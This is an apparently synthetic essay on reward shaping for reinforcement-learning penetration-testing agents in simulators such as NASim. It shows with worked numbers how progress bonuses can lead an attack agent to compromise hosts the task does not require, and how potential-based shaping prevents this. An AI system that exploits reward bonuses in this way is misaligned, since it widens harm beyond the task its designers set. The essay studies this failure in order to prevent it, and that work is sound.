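# Potential-based reward shaping as a guard against unnecessary compromise by attack agents

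## How simulated attackers are rewarded, and how a bonus can widen an attack

Penetration testing means attacking a computer system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses that an intruder could use. The work is slow and skilled testers are scarce, so researchers have long tried to automate it. One approach is reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The designer decides which events are rewarded and assigns each a number. For example, a simulated attacker might gain 100 points for reaching a database and lose 1 for every action it takes on the way.

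Designers often add smaller rewards for progress, such as one for each machine the agent takes over, because an agent that earns nothing until it reaches the database may never learn to reach it. These extra rewards can also change which attack is best. If every captured machine earns 5, the agent can score higher by breaking into machines that have nothing to do with the database. Potential-based reward shaping adds rewards for progress without changing which strategy is best on any given network, so it might guard against break-ins that the task does not require.

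Agents of this kind train mostly in simulators, largely because simulators are fast. The network attack simulator in Schwartz's *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (2018) ran about 17,000 to 126,000 actions per second on a laptop, depending on the size of the network, while a pair of virtual machines managed about four scans per second. *NASimJax* (Simon, Carrasquel and colleagues, 2026) describes NASim, the open-source package that grew out of that work, as the most widely adopted simulator of its type. NASim keeps the large number of states and actions of a real network, and the attacker's partial view of them, but drops most of the technical detail. NASimJax, a much faster redesign, leaves out detection and any response by a defender. In the simulation, therefore, nobody notices an extra break-in and no service goes down because of one, so the agent's only penalty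 for it is whatever the reward function assigns.

### An attack as a decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a series of decisions whose outcomes are partly random. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and the action. In Schwartz's version, the state records whether the attacker has compromised each machine, whether the machine is reachable, and whether each service on it is present, absent or unknown to the attacker. An action is a scan or an exploit aimed at one machine. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. An exploit can work only if the target is reachable, it runs the right service, and the firewall lets the traffic through. Even then, the exploit may fail by chance.

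In the same model, the reward for a step is the value of any newly compromised machine minus the cost of the action. An exploit that costs 3 and captures a machine worth 10 earns 7. If it fails, or if the machine is worth nothing, it earns −3.

An episode is one attack from start to finish. In NASimJax it ends once the agent has the required privileges on a fixed set of sensitive hosts, or when it runs out of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later rewards weighted down:

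R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ for the second, and so on, and γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1. At γ = 0.99, the value Schwartz used, a reward of 100 received ten steps from now counts for about 90. At γ = 1, delay alone does not reduce a reward's value.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy earns a higher expected return. (Many simulators hide part of the state, so that the agent has to act on what it has observed so far. This makes learning harder but leaves the definitions of reward and return as they are.)

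### Why designers pay for progress

A learning agent typically starts by acting more or less at random, and on all but very small networks random actions take a long time to reach the goal. NASim's *Benchmark Scenarios* reports that an agent choosing every action at random needs, on average over 100 runs, about 108 steps on a network of 3 hosts, 1,371 on one with 16, 6,304 on one with 38 and 17,211 on one with 95. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the goal, it learns nothing about where to go until it first gets there, and then it still has to work out which few of those thousands of actions mattered.

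A time limit makes this worse. In *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents*, Ondřej, Shin and colleagues (2026) set agents the task of finding one server and copying its data out, with 100 for success, −1 per step and −10 for a failed action. The random agent succeeded in 6.0% of episodes within the 100-step limit, so for one of their learning agents they added 50 whenever an action changed the state and subtracted 50 whenever it did not (they then divided the total by 10). The state in their simulator is the list of what the attacker has discovered and what it controls, so capturing any new host earns the 50, whether or not the host lies on the way to the data. After the step penalty, two such changes add 98, almost as much as the success reward. The agent won every episode on the networks it trained on, and none on a network with unfamiliar addresses. The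 researchers measured wins, return, episode length and the mix of action types, but not how many hosts the agent took over.

Other designers reward the agent for gathering information. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), the agent receives 1,000 for compromising its target host and 100 for learning facts about it, such as its operating system, and loses 10 for a wrong action. These rewards cannot widen the attack, because the target is the only machine the agent can break into. Simon and colleagues give 50 for a sensitive host and 1 for each newly discovered host, and they describe the latter as a mild incentive for exploration.

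On small networks, designers may not need extra rewards. Schwartz gave value only to the two sensitive machines among 16, worth 10 each. A random policy still solved between 40% and 97% of test runs within 500 steps, though it wasted a great many actions, and all three learning algorithms came close to the best possible score within two minutes of training. The case for extra rewards gets stronger as networks grow. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026), a study of agents that defend networks, describes a general trade-off. The agent must encounter the reward often enough in training, and the reward must match the goal. Frequent rewards tend to help with the first requirement but introduce bias on the second.

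### A network with one useless host

Three hosts are enough to show the bias. The attacker can reach host A from outside. From A it can reach the goal, G, and also B, a host that leads nowhere. Each compromise always succeeds and subtracts 3 from the reward. Taking G earns 100 and ends the episode, and there is no discounting. Suppose we then add a bonus of 5 for compromising A and another 5 for compromising B.

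| Route | Return without the bonus | Return with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A, then G | 100 − 6 = 94 | 94 + 5 = 99 |
| A, then B, then G | 100 − 9 = 91 | 91 + 10 = 101 |

Without the bonus, the optimal policy skips B, because the detour loses 3. With the bonus, the detour earns 5 and loses 3, so the optimal policy breaks into B before going on to G. An agent that takes the detour has therefore learned the best policy for the rewards it was given.

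The bonus on A is harmless here because the agent collects it on every route to G. A designer who knew the map could reward A and not B, and the direct route would then earn 99, against 96 for the route through B. But a designer who already knows which hosts lie on the route has little use for an agent that learns to find it. Simulators such as NASimJax also constantly generate new networks, so the bonuses have to apply to hosts in general.

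For a bonus of b, the direct route returns 94 + b and the detour returns 91 + 2b. The detour is better whenever b is more than 3, the reward lost by taking B. The value of G doesn't affect the comparison. With a bonus of 5, the detour would still return 2 more than the direct route if G were worth 10,000. If A led to ten hosts like B, the optimal policy would take all ten before finishing. A bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly is even worse. *A Layered Reference Model for Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning* (Cody, 2022) gives the example of a reward for crossing a network switch undetected, which could lead an agent to loop through hosts it has already exploited to cross the switch again.

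With discounting, the value of G affects which route is better, because a detour delays the reward for G. At γ = 0.99, the return with the bonus is about 98.0 for the direct route and 99.0 for the detour, so the detour is still better, but by half as much as without discounting. If G were worth 1,000, delaying it by one step would reduce its discounted value by nearly 10, and the direct route would be better. A larger reward for G can therefore prevent the detour, but how large it must be depends on the discount factor and the size of the bonus. Without discounting, no reward for G is large enough to make an optimal agent take the direct route.

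### Unnecessary by what standard

Judging the break-in at B unnecessary requires a standard that excludes the bonus. The base reward is the part of the reward that defines the goal, including any action penalties that the designer counts as part of the task. An intermediate reward is any reward added to it for steps short of the goal. An unnecessary compromise is the takeover of a host that the best strategy under the base reward alone would leave untouched. In the example, the base reward is the 100 for G and the penalty of 3 per compromise, the two bonuses are intermediate rewards, and the takeover of B is the unnecessary compromise.

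Compromising B may not count as unnecessary even if the attacker could reach G without it. Suppose the only exploit that works on G from A succeeds one time in five, while the firewall between B and G lets through another that always succeeds. Going straight from A to G now takes five attempts and costs 15 on average, for an expected return of 82. Going through B costs 6 after A and returns 91. The best strategy under the base reward therefore goes through B, so the compromise is not unnecessary.

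The definition also requires action costs or discounting, because without either, no break-in is wasteful under the base reward. Both routes in the original example would then return 100, and the base reward would not favour the narrower attack.

A harder problem is that the same reward can be base reward or intermediate reward, depending on the task. Schwartz points out that when a reward function gives positive value to certain machines, the attacker's goal is to compromise all of them as efficiently as possible. If the task in the three-host network is to own everything valuable, and A and B are worth 5 each, then the 5 for B is base reward. The returns are still 99 and 101, and the optimal policy still takes B, but compromising B is now part of the task. If the task is to reach the database on G, the 5 for B is an intermediate reward and compromising B is unnecessary.

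Published work contains both kinds of task. In the cyber-attack problem of *Projecting Latent RL Actions* (2026), the score is the percentage of nodes the attacker compromises, so each additional host raises it. Ondřej and colleagues instead set the attacker the task of taking data from one server. Other descriptions could fit either kind. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025), a study of attack agents in the simulator CyberBattleSim, gives example rewards of 100 for a domain controller (the server that manages accounts for a whole network) and 10 for a workstation. Whether the 10 is part of the goal or an aid to learning depends on the purpose of the attack, which can't be determined from the rewards alone.

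Cody treats this choice as a separate layer of design. The "task MDP" adapts a general network model to one activity, such as finding a path to a host or getting data out, by reallocating the reward or narrowing the set of states. Cody also doubts that a single large reward at the end can capture everything a realistic penetration test is meant to do. That seems right, and the definition of base reward allows for it, since the base reward can cover several targets or penalize noisy actions more than quiet ones. But judging a reward function first requires identifying which of its rewards and penalties define the goal.

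### Optimal agents and partly trained ones

The three-host example describes what an optimal agent would do, but a partly trained agent may behave differently. Without the bonus, it may still break into B because it is exploring or has not yet learned that B leads nowhere. With the bonus, it may go straight to G because it has never discovered that the detour earns more reward.

How close a trained agent comes to the best possible attack depends heavily on the size of the network. In one of Schwartz's 16-machine networks, the best possible score was 17: 10 for each of two sensitive machines, less 1 for each of three exploits. The neural-network agent scored exactly 17 in its best test run. It could only do so with three successful exploits and no other actions, so in that run it touched none of the other 13 machines. On the 40-host networks of Simon and colleagues, after a billion training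 steps, one algorithm solved about 37% of test networks and the other about 15%. They say neither result amounts to a meaningful policy.

An argument about optimal policies predicts the behaviour of agents like the first well. For agents like the second, it shows only which behaviour the rewards favour, and experiments are needed to find out what the agents do during training or at the end of it. The number of hosts such an agent captures reflects both the reward and unfinished learning. Separating the two effects requires comparing the same agent, trained for the same time on the same networks, with and without the bonus.

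## The shaping theorem and a test for published rewards

In the three-host network, breaking into B is worthwhile because the agent earns a bonus of 5 and keeps it. Potential-based shaping also rewards progress as it happens, but it subtracts that reward by the end of the episode, so a detour that leads nowhere earns nothing overall.

The designer starts by giving each state a number, the potential Φ, that expresses how promising the state is. For a network attack, the potential could be 5 for every host the attacker holds. On each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent then receives

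F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

in addition to the base reward. Without discounting, F is simply the change in potential: capturing a host adds 5, losing one subtracts 5, and a failed exploit adds nothing.

### The theorem and why it holds

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding a reward of this form never changes which policies are optimal. The result holds for any potential, any network and any exploit failure rates.

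The proof is short. Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N, where it ends. Over the whole episode, the shaping adds

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The opening bracket contains +γΦ(s₁), and the next one, once multiplied by γ, contains −γΦ(s₁), so these cancel. The same happens to the potential of every other state between the start and the end. What remains is

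γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀). The agent does not choose where it starts, so every episode from a given start gets the same adjustment, whichever hosts the agent attacked and whichever exploits failed. The expected return of every policy therefore changes by the same amount, and the policies keep their order. In a task that never ends, discounting takes the γᴺ term to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) points out that the argument also covers agents that see only part of the state, because the terms cancel in every episode.

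*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, presents a proof based on the value of each action. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). The amount subtracted depends on the state but not on the action, so the best action stays the best. In the three-host network without discounting, an attacker that holds A gets a return of 97 by taking G directly, or −3 + 97 = 94 by taking B first. With a potential of 5 per host, the returns are 92 and 89, so taking G directly is still better by 3.

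The same identity holds for policies that are not optimal, including those of partly trained agents. If an agent's shaped return is within 1 of the best possible, its base return is also within 1 of the best possible. Since the detour through B lowers the base return by 3, such an agent can take it in at most a third of its episodes.

The potential does not have to be accurate for any of this to hold. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, rely on this when they train a potential on the judgements of a small and fairly unreliable model. A bad potential can still do damage during training. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, a set of course slides, warns that it can slow learning down and send the agent exploring in the wrong places. (Shaping has much the same effect as starting the agent off with the potentials as its value estimates,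 as Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved.)

### What the converse does and doesn't imply

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. If an intermediate reward is not potential-based, adding it changes the optimal policy for some combination of transitions and base reward. According to their abstract, other transformations may yield suboptimal policies "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP".

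The idea behind the proof is to build an example that breaks the reward. Here is a version for tasks that end. Suppose the agent can go from state s straight to the end, or go to another state u first and then to the end. The intermediate reward is F(s, end) on the direct route and F(s, u) + γF(u, end) on the longer one. If these two amounts agree for every choice of s and u, then setting Φ(s) = −F(s, end) gives F(s, u) = γΦ(u) − Φ(s), and F was potential-based all along. So if F is not potential-based, the amounts must differ for some s and u, say by Δ. Now choose a base reward that makes the route with the smaller intermediate reward better by Δ/2. Adding F makes that route worse by Δ/2, and the optimal policy changes. (If F also depends on the action, two actions that lead to the same state but earn different amounts allow the same trick.)

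The person building an example can choose the base reward, but in a published simulator it is already fixed. If each compromise in the three-host network carried a penalty of 6 instead of 3, the base returns would be 88 for the direct route and 82 for the detour. Adding the same 5-point bonuses would give 93 and 92, so the direct route would still be best even though the bonuses are not potential-based.

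According to the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the converse is that potential-based shaping is the only kind of addition that works for all transitions and all base rewards. Once both are fixed, other additions may work too. People often leave out this condition and shorten the converse to "only potential-based rewards are safe", which Bahrpeyma (2026) also corrects when reviewing the field in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. A mismatch between a reward function and the formula is therefore a reason to check the numbers, but it doesn't show what the optimal attack is on any particular network.

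Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, analyzes shaping through the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each state. The total intermediate reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. With potential-based shaping, the counts cancel out of the sum because an agent leaves every state it enters, except the one where it stops. With other rewards, the counts generally remain, and whether they affect the best policy depends on the transitions. For instance, a reward of 1 on every step is harmless in a discounted task that never ends, since every policy collects 1/(1 − γ). In an attack that stops when the agent reaches its goal, the same reward encourages the agent to take longer.

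### Where the episode ends

The proof requires the final state to have a potential of zero. Grześ shows what can happen otherwise, using an example with two endings. One ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The agent starts from a state with a potential of zero. Its shaped reward is 1,000γ for the worthless ending and 100 + 10γ for the valuable one, so it prefers the worthless ending whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost any discount factor used in practice would therefore produce the wrong policy.

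Skipping the shaping on the last step does not fix this, although Grześ once proposed it. In the three-host network, if the shaping stops just before the agent takes G, the agent keeps the 5 it received for A and, if it also took B, the 5 for B. The returns are 99 and 101, the same as with the original bonus. The last step has to include the shaping, calculated with a final potential of zero, so that it subtracts the shaping reward the agent has built up.

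Time limits need the same treatment, because an attack that runs out of steps has also ended, and it can end in almost any state. Suppose the attacker holds A, one step remains, and the only exploit for G works 4% of the time. Trying it has an expected base reward of 1, which is 4 minus the cost of 3. Taking B has a base reward of −3. If the agent keeps its bonuses when time runs out, taking B is worth 2 and becomes the better choice. If the potential falls to zero instead, both options lose 5 and trying for G remains the better choice. Under Grześ's rule, the potential must be zero in whatever state an episode stops, even if that state has its ordinary potential in other episodes.

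With discounting and a long enough step limit, ignoring the rule may have little effect. Khabibullaev and Dandekar left the potential at its normal value when their agents reached the limit. At γ = 0.99 and a limit of 324 steps, the leftover term is at most 4% of the largest potential. With a limit of 100 steps, as in the experiments of Ondřej and colleagues, the same choice would raise that maximum to about 37%. Without discounting, it would be 100%.

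Some training code treats the time limit as an interruption rather than an ending, so the learning algorithm adds an estimate of the reward the attack would have earned had it continued. The potential should then keep its ordinary value at the time limit. If code mixes the two conventions, for example by setting the potential to zero while still estimating future reward, the guarantee no longer holds.

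Without discounting, the final potential can have any value, as long as it is the same for every ending, because it is added to the return once per episode. With discounting, a final potential of C contributes γᴺC, which depends on how long the attack took, so zero is the only safe choice.

The theorem and the terminal condition also hold when a defender learns in the simulation. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves a game's Nash equilibria unchanged, even if each player has its own potential. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, such that no player can do better by changing only its own. Lu and colleagues required a potential of zero in final states but did not explain why. Grześ did so with a two-player game, in which giving a large enough potential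 to an ending with a reward of −10 makes heading for that ending a new equilibrium.

### What is wrong with a one-time bonus

A one-time bonus fails as potential-based shaping only because the potential is not reset at the end of the attack. Let Φ be 5 for each of A and B that the attacker holds. The bonus on any step is then Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the shaping formula with γ = 1. Without discounting, the bonuses add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, or 5 times the number of bonus hosts the attacker owns at the end. This total is larger for policies that take more of these hosts.

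Making the agent repay the bonuses when it takes G restores the original returns:

| Step | Direct route | Route through B |
|---|---|---|
| Take A | −3 + 5 = 2 | −3 + 5 = 2 |
| Take B | (skipped) | −3 + 5 = 2 |
| Take G | 97 − 5 = 92 | 97 − 10 = 87 |
| Return | 94 | 91 |

The agent still gets a positive reward as soon as it takes A, which is what the designer wanted from the bonus. It also gets one for B, but taking B now increases the repayment.

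*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of automatically generated reward functions, draws the same distinction in general terms. Giving a bonus only the first time an agent reaches a milestone prevents the agent from collecting it repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which course of action is best.

(There is a further condition if a defender can take hosts back. A bonus that the agent earns only on the first capture matches a potential that counts hosts the attacker has ever held, so the state has to record that history.)

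With discounting, the one-time bonus differs from potential-based shaping on every step, and not only at the end. Adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) gives

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is potential-based shaping. The extra term is a small reward that the agent receives on every step while it keeps the host. At γ = 0.99, a host with a bonus of 5 yields 0.05 per step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar use a rearranged form of the same identity to study how shaping affects individual steps.

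A designer who subtracts the bonus at the end but forgets the discount factor has fixed only part of the problem. Suppose the agent gains 5 for capturing a host and loses 5 a hundred steps later. At γ = 0.99, the later loss is worth only 1.83 at the time of the capture, so the agent effectively keeps 3.17. Proper potential-based shaping removes this gain by also subtracting a little on each step in between.

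Discounting also pushes in the other direction, because a detour delays the goal. An attacker that holds A can take G immediately for 97. If it takes B first and keeps the bonus, it gets 2 now and 97 one step later, for a total of 2 + 97γ. The detour is better only if

2 + 97γ > 97, or γ > 95/97 ≈ 0.979

At γ = 0.99 the agent breaks into B, and at γ = 0.97 it goes straight to G. More generally, if a host costs c to compromise, has a bonus of b and takes one step, the detour is worthwhile when

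b > c + (1 − γ)W

where W is the best return available from that point without the detour. The term (1 − γ)W is the cost of waiting one step.

A lower discount factor is unreliable protection, because the value lost by waiting depends on W, and W is small when the goal is far away. At γ = 0.97, a reward of 100 fifty steps ahead is worth about 22 now, so one step of delay reduces that value by less than 0.7. An agent that ignores B when G is nearby would therefore break into B early in a long attack.

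### Loops

The best-known failures of reward shaping involve loops. Klassen cites a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist, rewarding it for riding towards a goal but not penalizing it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simplified version, every move has a reward of −1, and moving forward adds a bonus of 3. Going forward and then back gives a total of 2 − 1 = 1, and the cyclist can repeat this forever. With a potential that rises by 3 at each position, going back subtracts an extra 3, so the round trip totals −2, the same as without shaping.

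Individual transitions in a loop may earn shaping rewards, although people sometimes conclude that they can't. In the example, the forward move still earns 3. Without discounting, the shaping rewards around the whole loop must sum to zero, as Parr's slides correctly state. With discounting, even the sum is usually not zero. For a loop of L steps that starts and ends in state s, it is (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. For a potential of −1, a six-step loop at γ = 0.99 earns about 0.06. An agent that repeats the loop forever collects 1 in total, exactly what it would have collected from shaping by going to the goal. As Bahrpeyma correctly states, individual steps may earn a positive amount, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

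Khabibullaev and Dandekar used only the positive half of the shaping to train 20 agents to cross a small grid. The agents earned a bonus for each step closer to the goal and lost nothing for a step away. Moving back and forth between two cells forever was worth about 2.0, roughly as much as reaching the goal. None of the agents learned the task, and after training they moved in loops in almost every episode. When the researchers used the same distances as a potential, 17 of 20 agents learned the task at least in part.

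For network attacks, though, checking for loops is not enough. In many simulators a compromised host stays compromised, so the attacker can't loop back to an earlier state of ownership. A one-time bonus of the form Φ(s′) − Φ(s) passes the undiscounted loop test but still rewards the break-in at B, because the two routes end with different sets of compromised hosts.

### Other changes that leave the best policy alone

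Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue the ways a reward function can change without affecting the resulting behaviour. One of these is potential-based shaping, which they define as having a potential of zero in final states.

The simplest other change that preserves the best attack is multiplying the whole reward by a positive number. For example, Ondřej and colleagues divided their total reward by 10, which did not affect which attack was best. Multiplying only the bonus can change the best attack, because it changes the bonus relative to the action costs.

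Another entry, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. If an exploit works half the time, a bonus of 5 for success is equivalent to a bonus of 2.5 for every attempt. Redistribution preserves the value of every action, so a designer can't make an unsafe bonus safe by rewarding attempts instead of successes.

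The widest class contains every change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state of one particular MDP. Showing that a new reward belongs to it requires a function Ψ that assigns a value to each state. For every action, the expected new reward plus γΨ(next state) must be at most Ψ(current state), with equality exactly for the actions that were optimal before. Potential-based shaping always qualifies, and so do many bonuses that are not potential-based. In the three-host network at γ = 0.99, a bonus of 3 qualifies because the detour becomes worthwhile only above 3.97. If each compromise cost 1 instead of 3, the limit would be 1.99 and the same bonus would change the best attack. Because membership depends on the network's costs and transitions, it is little help to a designer whose simulator keeps generating new networks.

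A bonus can make a worse action more likely even when it leaves the best action unchanged, because many learning algorithms keep some randomness in the policy. Skalse and colleagues analyse the Boltzmann-rational policy, in which the odds between two actions depend exponentially on the difference in their values. For an attacker that holds A, going for G is worth 3.97 more than taking B first under the base reward. If those are the only two options and the inverse temperature, which controls the randomness, is 1, the attacker takes B about 2% of the time. The bonus of 3 narrows the gap to 0.97, and the attacker takes B about 27% of the time, although going straight to G is still the best action. Potential-based shaping keeps the figure at 2% because it shifts the values of both actions equally. Skalse and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping and S′-redistribution are the only reward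 changes that preserve this kind of policy.

That seems to me the strongest practical reason for preferring the potential-based form to a bonus that merely happens to be small enough.

### The test in four steps

These results lead to a procedure for judging a published reward function.

1. Name the goal. Decide what the attack is for and which rewards and costs express that.
2. Separate out the intermediate reward. It consists of everything that remains, including bonuses for captures and discoveries, payments for holding hosts, and any penalties that are there only to help the agent learn.
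3. Check whether the intermediate reward adds the same amount to every policy's return. Look for a potential that reproduces it, including the discount factor and the reset at the end. If there is one, the reward is safe on every network. If two routes from the same start collect different totals, no such potential exists.
4. If it fails, compare the bonus with the cost of earning it. Add up what an off-path host would earn the agent, then subtract the cost of the exploit, failed attempts and scans included, and the cost of delaying the goal. If the result is positive, the best policy breaks into the host.

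The comparison must use expected costs. Without discounting, an exploit that costs 3 per attempt and works half the time costs 6 on average, so a bonus of 5 would not justify it. For a holding payment, the comparison uses the total over all the steps the agent expects to keep the host. A detour of d steps delays the goal by the same number of steps, which reduces the discounted return by (1 − γᵈ)W.

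The first case is the reward that Ondřej and colleagues gave one of their agents. The base reward is the reward for copying out the data, minus the penalties for steps and failed actions. The intermediate reward is the 50 that the agent gains if an action changes the state and loses if it doesn't. It fails the third step because routes that include more hosts collect more of it. For the fourth step, suppose the attacker can reach an off-path host with an exploit that always works. Compromising that host earns 50, minus the step penalty of 1. At γ = 0.99, the delay would outweigh the remaining 49 only if the rest of the attack were worth more than 4,900. The success reward is 100, so on a network with such a host and enough time before the step limit, the best policy under this reward compromises the off-path host.

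## NASim: one-time bonuses for hosts and discoveries

In Ondřej and colleagues' simulator, the bonus of 50 is so much larger than the cost of an action that it clearly rewards unnecessary compromise. NASim's bonuses are about the same size as the costs of earning them, so whether an unnecessary compromise raises the attacker's total reward can depend on how many actions a takeover needs, how often exploits fail, and how much of the network the attacker has yet to see. It also depends on the version of NASim, because the reward has changed since 2018.

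### How the bonuses came in

Schwartz's original reward is the value of a captured machine minus the cost of the action. The user sets each machine's value, and the thesis's example of an ordinary machine has a value of 0. The cost can represent time, money, skill or the noise an action makes on the network. In the thesis's experiments, only the sensitive machines have any value, so capturing every valuable machine is the same goal as capturing every sensitive one.

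The published software separated these two goals. The September 2020 release notes for Schwartz's *Network Attack Simulator* (2020) mention a reward for discovering a host. The same release added privilege escalation, the step from an ordinary user's rights on a machine to full control of it, known as root access. In March 2021, Schwartz let users assign a value to any host and added a scenario with a honeypot, a decoy machine meant to catch intruders. Since December 2021, the agent has seen a host's value as soon as it gains any access to it, so that it can learn whether root access is worth the effort.

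Whether ordinary hosts carry a bonus by default depends on how the user builds the network. For scenarios written by hand, NASim's *Creating Custom Scenarios* gives ordinary hosts a default value of 0, as in the thesis. For randomly generated networks, NASim's *Scenario Generator* lists a default of 1 for each ordinary host and another 1 for each host the agent discovers. Every action also subtracts 1 from the reward by default, and each of the two sensitive hosts is worth 10.

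### What counts as the goal

The test begins by naming the goal, which NASim's sources describe in more than one way. The package's front page gives the goal for its small demonstration network as compromising every host with a non-zero value. Taken literally, that would include the decoy in a scenario with a honeypot. *Behaviour-Diverse Automatic Penetration Testing* (Yang and Liu, 2022) describes the objective as compromising all target hosts with positive value. In NASim's *Environment*, the attacker reaches the goal state by compromising all the sensitive hosts, and the episode ends there.

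These descriptions agree when only sensitive hosts have value. They disagree under the generator's defaults, where every host has a positive value but the attack ends once the sensitive hosts are compromised. The ending rule seems the better guide to the attack's goal. An ordinary host's value of 1 only just covers the cost of one exploit, which would be a strange choice if the goal were to take over the whole network. On this reading, the base reward consists of the sensitive hosts' values and the action costs, and the bonuses for ordinary hosts and discoveries are intermediate rewards.

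Someone who wants a broad attack can count the host values as part of the goal. Yang and Liu did this explicitly in a modified version of another simulator, where they gave the agent a separate reward for each host on which it raised its level of access. They call the choice between reaching the target quickly and holding more of the network "depth vs breadth", and an extra takeover serves the second of these stated objectives. They trained a range of agents that balance the two differently.

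If avoiding decoys is part of the task, a negative value for a decoy also belongs in the base reward. This penalty can lead the agent to compromise more hosts. If the shortest route runs through a decoy and the safe route runs through two ordinary hosts, the best strategy under the base reward may compromise both ordinary hosts, and neither compromise is then unnecessary.

### Which level of access earns the bonus

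A takeover may need one successful action or two, depending on when the agent receives the host's value. *Creating Custom Scenarios* states that the agent receives a sensitive host's value on gaining root access. For other hosts, it states that the agent receives the value when it compromises them, "same as for sensitive hosts", which also points to root access. The December 2021 change fits this reading, since seeing the value early would not help an agent decide whether to seek root access unless root access earned that value.

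(One consequence is that a decoy's penalty also applies only at root. An agent could take user access on a honeypot without paying it, although a real honeypot would probably raise the alarm at the first intrusion.)

The designer decides whether getting root access takes one action or two. A successful NASim exploit can give either user or root access. In the documentation's small example, it gives only user access, so the agent needs a separate privilege escalation to get root.

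Both kinds of bonus fail the third step of the test. NASim's *HostVector* lists what the simulator records about each host, including whether the attacker has discovered it, the level of access, its value and its discovery value. The bonuses earned so far can therefore be read from the state, like a potential, but NASim doesn't subtract them at the end. The agent can't collect either bonus twice for the same host, so it has no loop to exploit. The remaining step, the fourth, is to compare the bonus with the cost of earning it.

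### Three versions of the sum

The table shows what an attacker gains by taking one off-path host, assuming every action succeeds and there is no discounting. It leaves out scans and any discoveries that the takeover makes possible.

| Version | Value of ordinary host | Cost of exploit | Cost of escalation | Gain if one exploit gives root | Gain if escalation is also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
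| Thesis, 2018 | 0 | 1 | no such action | −1 | does not apply |
| Generator defaults | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 2025 study | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The thesis version has no intermediate reward, so no arithmetic is needed to see that it passes the test. Compromising an off-path host takes at least one exploit and earns no reward.

With the generator's defaults, compromising an extra host that takes only one exploit leaves the attacker's total reward unchanged. The narrow attack and the wider one are then both optimal, and a learning algorithm could settle on either. Under the base reward alone, the extra host would have lowered the total by 1. Any discounting or chance of failure breaks the tie by making the wider attack slightly worse. If the exploit works 90% of the time, for example, the attacker loses 1.11 on average getting it to work, and the wider attack earns 0.11 less than the narrow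 one.

*Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (Simon, Libin and Mees, 2025) introduces StochNASim, a version of NASim that generates a new network of 5 to 8 hosts for every episode, and compares ways of giving the agent a memory of what it has seen. The agent has to get root access on two sensitive hosts worth 100 points each. An ordinary host is worth 5. Each exploit or escalation subtracts 3 points, and each scan subtracts 1.

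In StochNASim, the agent receives a host's value only after a successful privilege escalation, which requires user access first. Compromising an off-path host therefore takes an exploit and an escalation, each with a penalty of 3, so the net reward is 5 − 6 = −1 if both succeed on the first try. Each action has a success rate of 0.9, which raises its average penalty to 3/0.9 = 3.33 and lowers the expected net reward to about −1.67. Scanning the host for its operating system, services and processes subtracts another 3 in total. If one exploit gave root access, the net reward would be 5 − 3 = 2, and the best policy would compromise every off-path host it could reach.

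So the host bonus does not make an off-path takeover worthwhile in this study. The margin is thin, and it comes from the access rules and not from the reward values. A designer who copied the same values into a scenario where exploits give root directly would get the opposite result. With a success rate of 0.8 and one scan, the gain would be

5 − 3/0.8 − 1 = 0.25

which is still positive. It reaches zero at a success rate of 0.75, or at 0.6 if the agent doesn't need the scan. NASim's generator has an option that draws success rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Without a scan, hosts with those rates would earn the attacker −5, 0 and 1.67, so the best policy would pick off the easy machines and leave the hard ones alone.

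Even in the study's own version, the bonus affects what the agent does to a host it has already entered. Suppose the agent is looking for the second sensitive host and gains user access on a machine that turns out to be ordinary. It has already incurred the penalty for the exploit. Escalating to root access now carries a penalty of 3.33 and earns 5, so the best policy is to finish the takeover, at least if delay reduces later rewards only slightly. Under the base reward alone, the agent would stop at user access and move on. The bonus deepens the compromise of this host without adding another, but on a real machine the difference between user and root access could matter a good deal.

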